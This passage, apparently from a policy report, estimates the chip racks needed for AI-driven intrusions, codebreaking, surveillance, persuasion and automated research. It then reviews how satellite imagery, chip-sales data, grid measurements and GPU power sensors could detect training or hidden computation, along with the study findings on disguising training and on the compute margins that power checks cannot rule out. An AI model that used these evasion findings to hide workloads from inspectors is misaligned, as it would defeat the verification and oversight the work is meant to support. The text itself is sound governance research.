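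A larger project gives a similar answer, though the estimate is less direct. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, spent 24 days writing a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills about 15,000 pages, and the computer-checked version is 43.1 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's two runs used about 460 and 1,080 output tokens per line of finished proof. If Axiom's agents used a similar number of tokens per line, they wrote 20 to 46 billion tokens, which would require one to two racks for 24 days, or 9 to 21 racks with the tenfold allowance.

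Published reports of successes leave out the cost of failures. *AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks that involved translating advanced mathematics into Lean, at a total cost of $125,606. Failed runs accounted for 62% of this. A failed run cost $57 on average, compared with $28 for a successful one, and the 59 tasks that no model solved cost almost $30,000. A state working on problems at the limit of its models' abilities should expect to spend most of its compute on failed attempts.

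Routine research calculations need far less compute. A typical problem in Chandra and colleagues' collection would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 for 116 dollars, writing about 18,400 tokens per problem. Even with the tenfold allowance, one rack could work through about 4,900 such problems a day. However, these calculations used known methods, and Chandra and colleagues note that agents still choose research questions poorly.

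A token count alone is a poor measure of footprint. In the same tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 problems using 27 times as many tokens as Astra, at about a third of the cost.

### Codebreaking

Neither language models nor the chips that run them could break a modern cipher by trying every key. A 128-bit key has 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Even if the 48,000 racks could test one key per FLOP, which is far too optimistic, they would need more than 100 million years on average to find the right one.

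An AI codebreaker would instead look for a mathematical shortcut in the cipher or a mistake in the software that implements it. Looking for software mistakes is ordinary vulnerability research, which needs few chips, as described above. Looking for a shortcut is closer to research mathematics, and there are no public token counts for it. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods behind the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026.

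One attempt the size of the Fermat project would occupy a handful of racks for a day. But nobody knows how likely each attempt is to succeed, and a determined state might make many. A thousand attempts of 2 billion output tokens each, spread over a month, would need about 74 racks for a model like Kimi K2.6, or 740 with the tenfold allowance. Those 740 racks would be 1.5% of the total and draw 89 to 104 megawatts. Using a shortcut may also take a lot of conventional computing, which would have its own footprint.

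### Intelligence analysis and persuasion

Intelligence services don't publish their token use, so any estimate has to start from assumptions. A service would need about 35 racks running Kimi K2.6 to read everything a billion people write or say on the phone, assuming 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) per person per day. On short requests, each rack reads about 3.3 million tokens a second while writing notes an eighth as long.

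A service could lower this further by having a much smaller model discard uninteresting material first. Closer analysis would raise it, because an agent that follows a lead across many documents has a long context and keeps going back to it. Ten thousand analyst agents would need the same 34 to 340 racks as ten thousand intruders. Transcribing telephone calls and analysing pictures or video take extra compute, so a service with a large archive of images could need considerably more.

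The number of chips needed for mass persuasion depends more on timing. Suppose a chatbot writes 2,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million people, in requests like those of Epoch AI's shortest setting. This takes about six racks if the requests are spread evenly over the day, and 33 if they all come in the same four hours of the evening. With the tenfold allowance, the range is 56 to 330 racks. Such an operation would look like a moderately popular consumer chatbot, and might well be run through one.

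### Automated AI research

The closest thing to data on automated AI research is technology companies' internal use of AI. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which it converts to about 1 million output tokens per person per day. According to other reports, some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. For comparison, an agent writing 35 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3 million a day.

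At the middle context setting, Meta's entire use would fit on about seven racks running Kimi K2.6. Replacing or multiplying a laboratory's engineers with 10,000 agents therefore also needs 34 to 340 racks.

Ambitions for automated research are usually larger than that. A million agents at long context would need about 3,400 racks for a model like Kimi K2.6. That is 7% of the world's Blackwell racks at the end of 2025, and they would draw 400 to 470 megawatts. With the tenfold allowance, the agents would need 34,000 racks, about 70% of the total, and more than 4 gigawatts.

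Research agents also need chips for experiments. An agent with an idea for a better training method has to train models to test it, and an operator with a million agents would have a very long queue of ideas to test. Experiments may limit how many agents are worth running, but they would also raise the total number of chips needed above the inference figures. Some of the extra chips would be used for training runs, which analysts already know how to look for.

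### Few racks or much of a fleet

The table lists these estimates in order of size. Only the Fermat project has a disclosed token count, duration and number of agents, but its number of racks is inferred.

| Use | Racks, model like Kimi K2.6 | Racks, tenfold allowance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days | 1–2 | 9–21 | Duration and length of proof disclosed, tokens inferred |
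| Proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours | 2 | 19 | Tokens and duration disclosed |
| 100,000 searches for software flaws a day | 1–3 | 14–33 | Tokens per search measured, number assumed |
| Daily conversations with 100 million people | 6–33 | 56–330 | Assumed |
| 10,000 network intrusions at once | 34 | 340 | Tokens per attack from AISI's tests, number and speed assumed |
| Reading the daily text and calls of a billion people | 35 | 350 | Assumed |
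| 1,000 Fermat-sized attempts on a cipher in a month | 74 | 740 | Size of attempt disclosed, number assumed |
| 1 million AI research agents | 3,400 | 34,000 | Assumed |

Every use except the million research agents needs less than 2% of the 48,000 racks. An operator could expand almost any of these uses by adding targets or attempts, but would have to add a great many to use a large share of the racks. Even with the tenfold allowance, it would take about 140,000 simultaneous intrusions to use 10% of them.

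No single operator owns all those racks, however. For a company with 1,000 of them, 34 racks are about 3% of its capacity and 340 are about a third. The same operation could go unnoticed at one of the largest American cloud companies but be very disruptive at a small national laboratory. A country with few chips would find it harder to hide a given use, although it could choose a smaller model and accept worse results.

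### Falling prices

The number of chips these uses need is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla tracked the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of AI tests, on the cheapest model able to reach a given score. The median decline was 73-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to better-measured trends was 27-fold, excluding one score level that the very expensive o1 had distorted. Including that level raises the average to 32,000-fold, so none of these numbers is precise. Ruiloba Portilla also cites two earlier estimates of how fast token prices fall. Epoch AI's ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, and the other was 82-fold.

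If the number of chips fell as fast as the price, a use that needs 340 racks today would need about 13 in a year at the 27-fold rate and 5 at the 73-fold rate. The real decline is probably slower. Part of any price cut comes out of the seller's profit, which doesn't change the number of chips needed. A small new model can also match an older one's test scores without performing as well on a long cyber intrusion or a hard proof.

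Prices of frontier models fall much more slowly. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor. Most of the saving comes later, when a smaller model can do what only the largest could do before. Epoch AI expects tokens from large models to become more expensive for a while, because demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year while the world's capacity to supply them grows 3.4-fold.

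That growth in capacity makes a use that needs a fixed number of chips harder to find, even if models don't improve. If 10,000 agents still need 34 racks, their share of the world's capacity would be 3.4 times smaller after one year and almost 12 times smaller after two.

A strategic use therefore tends to need the most chips when it first becomes possible, while only the newest and most expensive models can do it. For perhaps a year or less, an analyst who could detect a diversion of 300 racks could notice 10,000 intrusions. After that, the diversion would be as large only if the operator chose to carry out far more intrusions.

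## What data centres and chip purchases show from outside

Three hundred of the racks in these estimates would draw about 36 to 42 megawatts, at most a quarter of what one large Chinese campus can use. An analyst has to know which facilities exist and how many chips they hold to notice a diversion of that size.

### Measuring a data centre

Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI data centres, which it launched in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its researchers find most sites through news reports, company announcements and other databases, then buy satellite images of them. They look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation, a combination that warehouses rarely have.

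Nobody can see the chips from above, so the researchers work from heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. They count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from its type, its size and its fans, and calculate

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is what the computers alone can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, a count of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, led to an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow through the towers, given in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same figure.

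Dividing a data centre's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, gives the number of chips. If the chip type is unknown, Epoch AI assumes the data centre holds the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier.

In theory, the cooling estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. When checked against other evidence, the estimates have been between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but Epoch AI had tuned its model on the same reference data, so the estimates may be worse for new sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's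 standard buildings, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside.

Paper records help catch such mistakes. American operators need air-quality permits for diesel generators, and the applications list the number and size of the generators. Utilities and grid operators announce big new connections. Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. An analyst looking at a country that publishes less would have fewer estimates to compare.

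Companies' own statements are less reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* followed the construction of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the frame seems to have been nearly complete only in August.

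The same study examined Colossus, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). One substation there was about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 megawatts, so the study inferred a similar capacity, which the utility's plans confirmed. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. Permits could also mislead, as they covered 15 gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35.

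The study concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but poor for finding unknown sites or tracking activity in finished ones. An analyst may therefore have a year or two of warning before new capacity opens, but see very little change after that.

### Coverage, and the case of China

Epoch AI's *Data centers* estimates that the 96 sites in the database have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and hold 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database misses many sites under 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI says that sites of this size could add up to a significant amount.

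Coverage of China is thin. Globaia's *The Build-out* points out that only three of the 86 sites then in the database were Chinese, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds for the same reason. Outsiders mostly lack detail about individual buildings, but the industry itself isn't hidden. The city of Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia advertises itself as "fertile land for tokens", and Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) describes it as the country's largest base for AI computing.

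The fullest public study of a Chinese site is of Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found almost identical three-storey buildings in three zones. They ruled out powerful AI chips in one zone because it had so few cooling towers. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

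They also found signs that three of the four were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured ghosts, which appear when something moves while the satellite records each colour in turn. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also reports parked cars and a local government notice that a fourth building had passed its completion filing. These signs indicate that a building is switched on, but they are weak evidence of how hard its chips are working.

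Cottier and Bye estimate that the three running buildings at Horinger hold 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The 340 racks that 10,000 agents might need hold about 61,000, counting each chip as 2.5 H100-equivalents. Horinger's true capacity could therefore exceed the estimate by 60,000, almost as much as those racks hold, and still fall within the interval.

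Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which chips a site uses. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a campus with 169 megawatts of IT power, about the same as the running part of Horinger, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI believes that Alibaba uses the H20, a chip Nvidia made weaker to comply with American export rules. Someone who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chip would misestimate the computing capacity by a factor of two and a half.

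A list of sites inside China would also leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. If both figures are about right, an analyst who studied only Chinese territory would miss about half of the computing power available to Chinese companies.

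### Why inference can be spread out

An ordinary training run split between distant sites would lose a lot of time exchanging results. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights and exchange two bytes per weight at every step. Each exchange is 2 terabytes and takes 40 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link.

Separate inference requests need no such exchange. The rack in Epoch AI's estimate generates 400,000 tokens a second, which is about 1.6 megabytes of text at four characters per token, and takes in about eight times as much. A good home broadband line could carry both. Distance also adds little delay. A signal in optical fibre takes about 4 milliseconds to travel the 350 kilometres from Beijing to Ulanqab and back, while an agent generating 35 tokens a second takes 29 milliseconds per token.

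The chips that hold one copy of a large model have to exchange data quickly, which sets a minimum size for each site. One rack is enough for Kimi K2.6, so an operator could put the 34 racks needed for 10,000 agents in 34 different buildings. Even 340 racks in one building would draw only 49 to 67 megawatts, including cooling, which is below the size at which Epoch AI's coverage becomes dependable.

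This contrast is getting weaker, partly because training can also be spread across sites. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning generates practice attempts, which is inference during training. Scattered sites can generate these attempts and send back text, although they periodically need fresh copies of the weights. Other methods let each site train alone for many steps before exchanging results. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that a Chinese network linking 40 cities achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl is a data-centre contractor, and I would want to see a frontier model trained on the network before believing the number.

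Some inference is moving into the same large sites as training, because big batches on closely linked chips are cheaper per token and the largest models need more chips for each copy. Cottier and Bye note that Huawei's documents describe the servers at Horinger as suited to both training and inference. Outsiders can therefore no longer treat a large campus as good evidence of a training run, or infer from the lack of one that a country has little inference capacity.

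### Chips for inference

Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, the stage in which a model generates tokens, so a chip meant for decode should have high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic throughput. The table compares several chips by this ratio, using their makers' published figures. The figures for the two Ascend 950 chips come from plans Huawei announced in 2025.

| Chip | Arithmetic (H100-equivalents) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Bandwidth per H100-equivalent |
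|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 3.35 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 27 |
| Google Ironwood (TPUv7) | 2.3 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8 |

Google introduced Ironwood in 2025 as its first chip designed for inference, but its ratio of compute to memory bandwidth is almost the same as that of Nvidia's general-purpose chips. Google also links thousands of Ironwood chips into one system, which is at least as useful for training as for inference. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT differ more from each other. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth, and the 950DT for decode and training, which both benefit from fast memory.

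Export rules limited the H20's arithmetic speed but left it with more memory bandwidth than an H100. It takes about seven H20s to match one H100 in arithmetic, so training on them is slow and expensive. But when bandwidth is the limit, a single H20 can generate tokens roughly as fast as an H100.

Counting memory bandwidth changes the comparison between the two Chinese campuses. Zhangbei's 32,000 H100-equivalents correspond to about 210,000 H20s, which have as much memory bandwidth as 250,000 H100s. Horinger's chips have about as much as 100,000 H100s. Horinger therefore has two and a half times Zhangbei's arithmetic capacity but only about 40% of its bandwidth. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that arithmetic alone doesn't describe a chip, and leaving out bandwidth can seriously distort an estimate of inference capacity.

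Some chips are of little use for training. Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, makes chips that keep a model's weights in very fast memory on the chip itself. Groq's first chip had only 230 megabytes of this memory, so running Kimi K2.6 would take more than 2,000 chips. Training it would take far more, because a common training method stores about 16 bytes per weight, compared with half a byte for running the model.

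Most chips can do both training and inference, and software is often a bigger obstacle to training than the hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and badly documented, though they can train on Chinese chips at extra cost. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already serve popular models and are beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

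An operator can also stop an experiment and use its chips for inference the same day, without making a purchase that outsiders could notice. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, so in principle it could have doubled its inference without buying more chips.

### What a purchase indicates

A company that buys inference chips expects to run a lot of inference. It might be planning test-time scaling for a strategic use, or it might have more customers. Customer demand is enough to explain almost every such purchase. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30% in early 2026, as demand for coding and agent products grew. Longer reasoning for paying customers is also test-time scaling, so even a company that bought chips specifically for test-time scaling might not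 be planning a strategic use.

Such a purchase is a weak indicator by Grabo's test of rarity, because companies make purchases like it all the time and nothing follows. Its size doesn't make it a much stronger one. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so deliveries averaged about 36,000 a day. The 340 racks, at 61,000 H100-equivalents, would be less than two days' deliveries.

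An unusual buyer would be more informative. If a military research institute with no customers bought 340 racks, demand from users could not explain the order. A careful state would avoid such a purchase by renting from a commercial cloud or using the chips of a company that already has millions of users.

The same operation would be easier to detect in China's chip totals, though still not easy. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. These are equal to about 690,000 H100s, so 61,000 H100s would be 9% of the total. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. A large part of the reason is Huawei's limited supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026,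 falling to 11 times in 2028. Analysts might therefore learn more about how quickly China's inference capacity can grow from memory supplies than from the number of processors.

Imports could increase China's computing power faster than domestic production could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that if the United States allowed the export of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

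### Who holds the world's chips

Analysts can estimate the total number of AI chips without inspecting data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales splits chip companies' published revenue among their chip models, then divides by price to estimate how many of each were sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. A separate database uses customs records to estimate where chips go. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that the estimates of Chinese ownership omit smuggled chips.

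Perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were installed and running, depending on how long installation takes. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total. Google alone had about a quarter.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five best-supplied frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and image generators, among other things. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives new estimates for each developer, and the middle values add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents.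 That is 38% of the operating total if the total was 16 million, but 51% if it was 12 million, so the conclusion that the five used less than half depends on chips having gone into service fairly quickly.

An analyst who watched only the best-known laboratories would miss roughly half or more of the world's chips, and a state with access to a good model's weights could run it on any suitable chips among those.

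### An upper limit

An analyst can use chip counts and buildings together to rule out some claims about what an operator is doing. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents equal about 450 of the racks used in the earlier estimates. With long inputs and a model like Kimi K2.6, they could run at most about 130,000 agents at once, or 13,000 with the tenfold allowance for a more demanding model. An analyst could therefore refute a claim that a million such agents were running there from the cooling towers alone.

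A limit for a whole country is less firm. If Chinese companies own a million H100-equivalents and rent another million abroad, China could run about 3.3 million agents, or 330,000 with the allowance. Smuggled chips and those delivered during 2026 would raise the limit. Chips with high memory bandwidth, such as the H20, would raise it further for work with short inputs. Ten thousand agents would use 0.3% to 3% of this capacity, and an analyst could not tell whether they were running by counting chips or buildings.

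It can be hard for outsiders to tell even who is using a data centre's chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as the possible owner and user of the chips at one of China's largest AI sites. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. The public learned of this from the companies' agreement, because changing tenants requires no new building, substation or cooling tower.

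## What power draw and network traffic reveal about a workload

A data centre's power draw depends on what its chips are doing from one second to the next. The pattern may well have changed when Anthropic took over the chips at Colossus 1, for example, even though the buildings stayed the same. Someone who measures power draw can often tell training from inference, but telling one inference job from another is much harder.

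### Why training has a rhythm

In a synchronous training run, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle together. Each chip computes how the weights should change for its share of the data, then all the chips pause to exchange and combine their results. They draw close to their maximum power while computing and much less while communicating. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth these swings, reports that an H100's power draw falls by about 80% almost instantly. Because the chips pause together, the whole facility's power draw rises and falls with them.

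Researchers often put this cycle at about a second, but many real runs are slower. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, used the one-second figure in a model of training power, citing reports that link AI data centres to grid oscillations near one cycle a second. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose cycles lasted from one second to tens of seconds. The length depends on model size, the amount of data in each step and how the operator divides the work. Large clusters also stop regularly to save their progress. Power then drops steeply and returns tens of seconds later, according to the Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

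During inference, power draw fluctuates irregularly across a broad band of frequencies because the work has no common cycle. A server generates tokens in steps, but it adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. It also switches between processing prompts, which takes more power, and generating answers. Ricardo Bianchini of Microsoft said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that inference draws much less power than training because interactive use leaves chips partly idle.

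Separate inference servers also smooth each other out. Suppose a facility has M servers, each with average power μ and a typical fluctuation σ. Their average power adds up to Mμ. If they fluctuate independently, some rise while others fall, and the total fluctuates by only σ√M. So

relative fluctuation = σ√M ÷ Mμ = (σ/μ) ÷ √M.

A facility running inference on 50,000 H100s, in 6,250 servers of eight chips, would draw 25 megawatts if each server averaged 4 kilowatts. If each server's draw typically varied by 40%, independently of the others, the total would fluctuate by about 126 kilowatts, or 0.5%. If the same chips trained one model at 700 watts each, they would draw 35 megawatts, and an 80% fall would produce a swing of 28 megawatts. Ko and Zhu assume a fall of only about 30% in their model, which would still produce a swing of more than 10 megawatts. The training swing is therefore roughly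 80 to 220 times as large as the inference fluctuation.

Real inference is less smooth than this, because demand can rise on every server at once. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) estimated whole sites' power use from measurements of single servers. It found that planners who assume a constant average miss peaks, ramps and how much servers' peaks coincide.

### What an electricity company can see

The best public measurements of a real training site come from Dominion Energy, an American electricity company. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) studied a 100-megawatt AI training load that Dominion had recorded for more than a year. The data came from phasor measurement units, grid instruments that typically take about 30 readings a second. The load swung at 0.4 hertz, or once every two and a half seconds. Dominion at first mistook this for a stability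 problem in the grid, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026).

The pattern at the site would last for days or weeks and then change abruptly. On 22 July, for example, the 0.4-hertz cycle vanished. Mishra and colleagues wrote software to find such changes. It calculates which frequencies are present in each minute of data, reduces them to a few combined measures, and splits the record wherever a split improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. In a three-hour test, it marked ten changes, which enclosed all five major bursts of a faster fluctuation, and none in the quiet periods.

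An electricity company could therefore estimate when a customer starts, stops or reconfigures a training run without any sensor on the chips, but it would be less sure of the cause. Cheerla and Yogarathnam point out that a recorder at the grid connection cannot always distinguish a drop in computing from a switch to backup power. Unstable backup-power equipment made another data centre on Dominion's network, which was not training AI, oscillate at more than 14 hertz for over two hours.

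Training shared between sites may be visible at several substations. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes an index for detecting this from readings that grid operators routinely collect. The index is the share of the total variation in power that a single common pattern can explain. It would be about 1/N for N substations with independent loads, and 1 for loads that move exactly together. With three substations, an analyst would look for a rise from about 0.33 towards 1. Separate inference jobs would not cause this rise over short periods, though a shared evening peak in demand could.

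These signals may fade as companies protect the grid from power swings. Southern Company, another American utility, limits a facility's power oscillation to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz. The 28-megawatt swing in the example above would break that limit. In a test on a recorded power trace, the *EasyRider* design spread abrupt changes in power draw over 30 seconds or more. If such equipment becomes standard, a training site's power draw could look smooth from the grid even if its operator isn't trying to hide anything.

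### Experiments in telling training from inference

Researchers have also tested sensors much closer to the chips, mostly with arms-control agreements in mind. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work covered inference and three forms of training on 17 language models, as well as 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip.

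A classifier then sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Of the 930 recordings, 510 were of training, so labeling every recording as training would have been right 55% of the time. Training stood out most clearly when the chip updated the weights, a step that inference lacks. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's arithmetic units do less work and its power draw briefly dips.

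This signal comes from a single chip, so it differs from the facility-wide rhythm, which arises when chips wait for one another. On one A100, an older Nvidia chip, power draw was about 370 watts and varied by only a few watts over the training cycle. The 97% result therefore doesn't predict how accurate a meter at the edge of a large facility would be.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from the sensors built into the chips, which report nine quantities, including power, temperature and memory use. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the 30-second periods without training. It also worked well on undisguised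 jobs when tested on a type of chip left out of its training data.

The operator's own software handles the power and network readings, so an inspector could trust them only with tamper-resistant hardware. A foreign intelligence service would have to break into the operator's systems to get them, and once inside it might learn more from the job names.

Readings from a facility meter are closer to what an outsider might obtain. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a data centre where either a large training run or inference accounts for 90% of the peak power, with a few small training jobs in the background in both cases. The detector must use five minutes of readings to decide whether the main workload is training or inference.

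Looking for a single fixed frequency works badly, because slow chips, congested links and changes in temperature make the training cycle drift. The detector instead uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how far each frequency stands out from the others in its frame, which is its contrast. Then it looks for a path from frame to frame that stays on high-contrast frequencies without jumping about. Each jump to a neighbouring frequency costs one point, so

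score = (total contrast along the path − number of jumps) ÷ number of frames.

Training produces a strong line that the path can follow, while inference produces only scattered peaks. Kimpson and colleagues set the detector's threshold so that 1% of inference recordings raised a false alarm. The detector caught at least 96% of the training recordings, however much the cycle drifted. The better of two fixed-frequency tests caught 98% when the cycle was steady, but only 23% when it typically drifted by 0.4 hertz.

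The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. An ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would not show the cycle at all.

The test used no measurements from a real facility. Ko and Zhu had based their model of training on published data, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference model themselves and did not check it against measured power. They simulated inference as one large server with strong fluctuations, which probably made detection harder than it would be at a site with thousands of independent servers. But they also made it easier by having the detector search only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. That range would include the cycles of the Dominion run but miss cycles that take tens of seconds.

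The detector also responds to any regular cycle, not just those from training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with such a cycle, and three classifiers more elaborate than the detector labelled each load as training at least 97% of the time. One of these loads was inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. They warn that large offline inference jobs, and servers that only process prompts, may have a similar rhythm. Even with a perfect meter, an analyst could therefore mistake a large strategic use of inference for a training run.

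All three studies also tested operators who tried to disguise their training, and found that disguise is possible but generally reduces speed or learning efficiency.

### How much computing a power reading allows

Power might at least limit how much computing a site is doing, whatever its purpose. The same three researchers examined this in a second paper, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. They start from the relation

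power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

A meter measures only total power. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. In tests on an A100, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, a factor of 25. Two workloads with the same power reading can therefore be doing very different amounts of computation.

One study considered an inspector who trusts the power meter, knows what work the operator has declared and can confirm that work's number format. In the worst case, it estimated, the meter reading still could not rule out extra computation equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for the declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because the extra computation could use a faster number format. This upper limit may be impossible to reach in practice, but experiments showed that at least 0.41 times that capacity was possible.

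The limit fell further to 0.059, or about 6% of capacity, if the inspector reran the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed and assumed that any hidden work resembled one of two measured examples. Nobody has a deployable way to check the clock speed from outside.

Running 10,000 agents on a model like Kimi K2.6 takes about 3% of a fleet of 1,000 racks. The agents would fit within the 6% figure if that figure held for a whole fleet, which Kimpson and colleagues have not shown. The operator might not even need to hide the agents if it has told inspectors only that its chips are running inference, because a strategic use of inference would match that declaration.

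### One kind of inference and another

The experiments above treat inference as a single category. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a method that can make finer distinctions. The method is trained on permitted work and flags anything else.

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours while it ran a small model with 168 million weights. A detector built from recordings of prefill (reading the prompt), decode (writing the output) and an idle chip flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson tried to hide. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 complete episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

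The detector could also tell the two stages of inference apart. When Kimpson left prefill out of the permitted recordings, the detector flagged every period of prefill as unfamiliar. When prefill was included, it flagged only 1 of 170 periods, although those periods came from the same recording it had learned from. An inspector with such a detector might notice a server switching from writing short answers to reading long documents.

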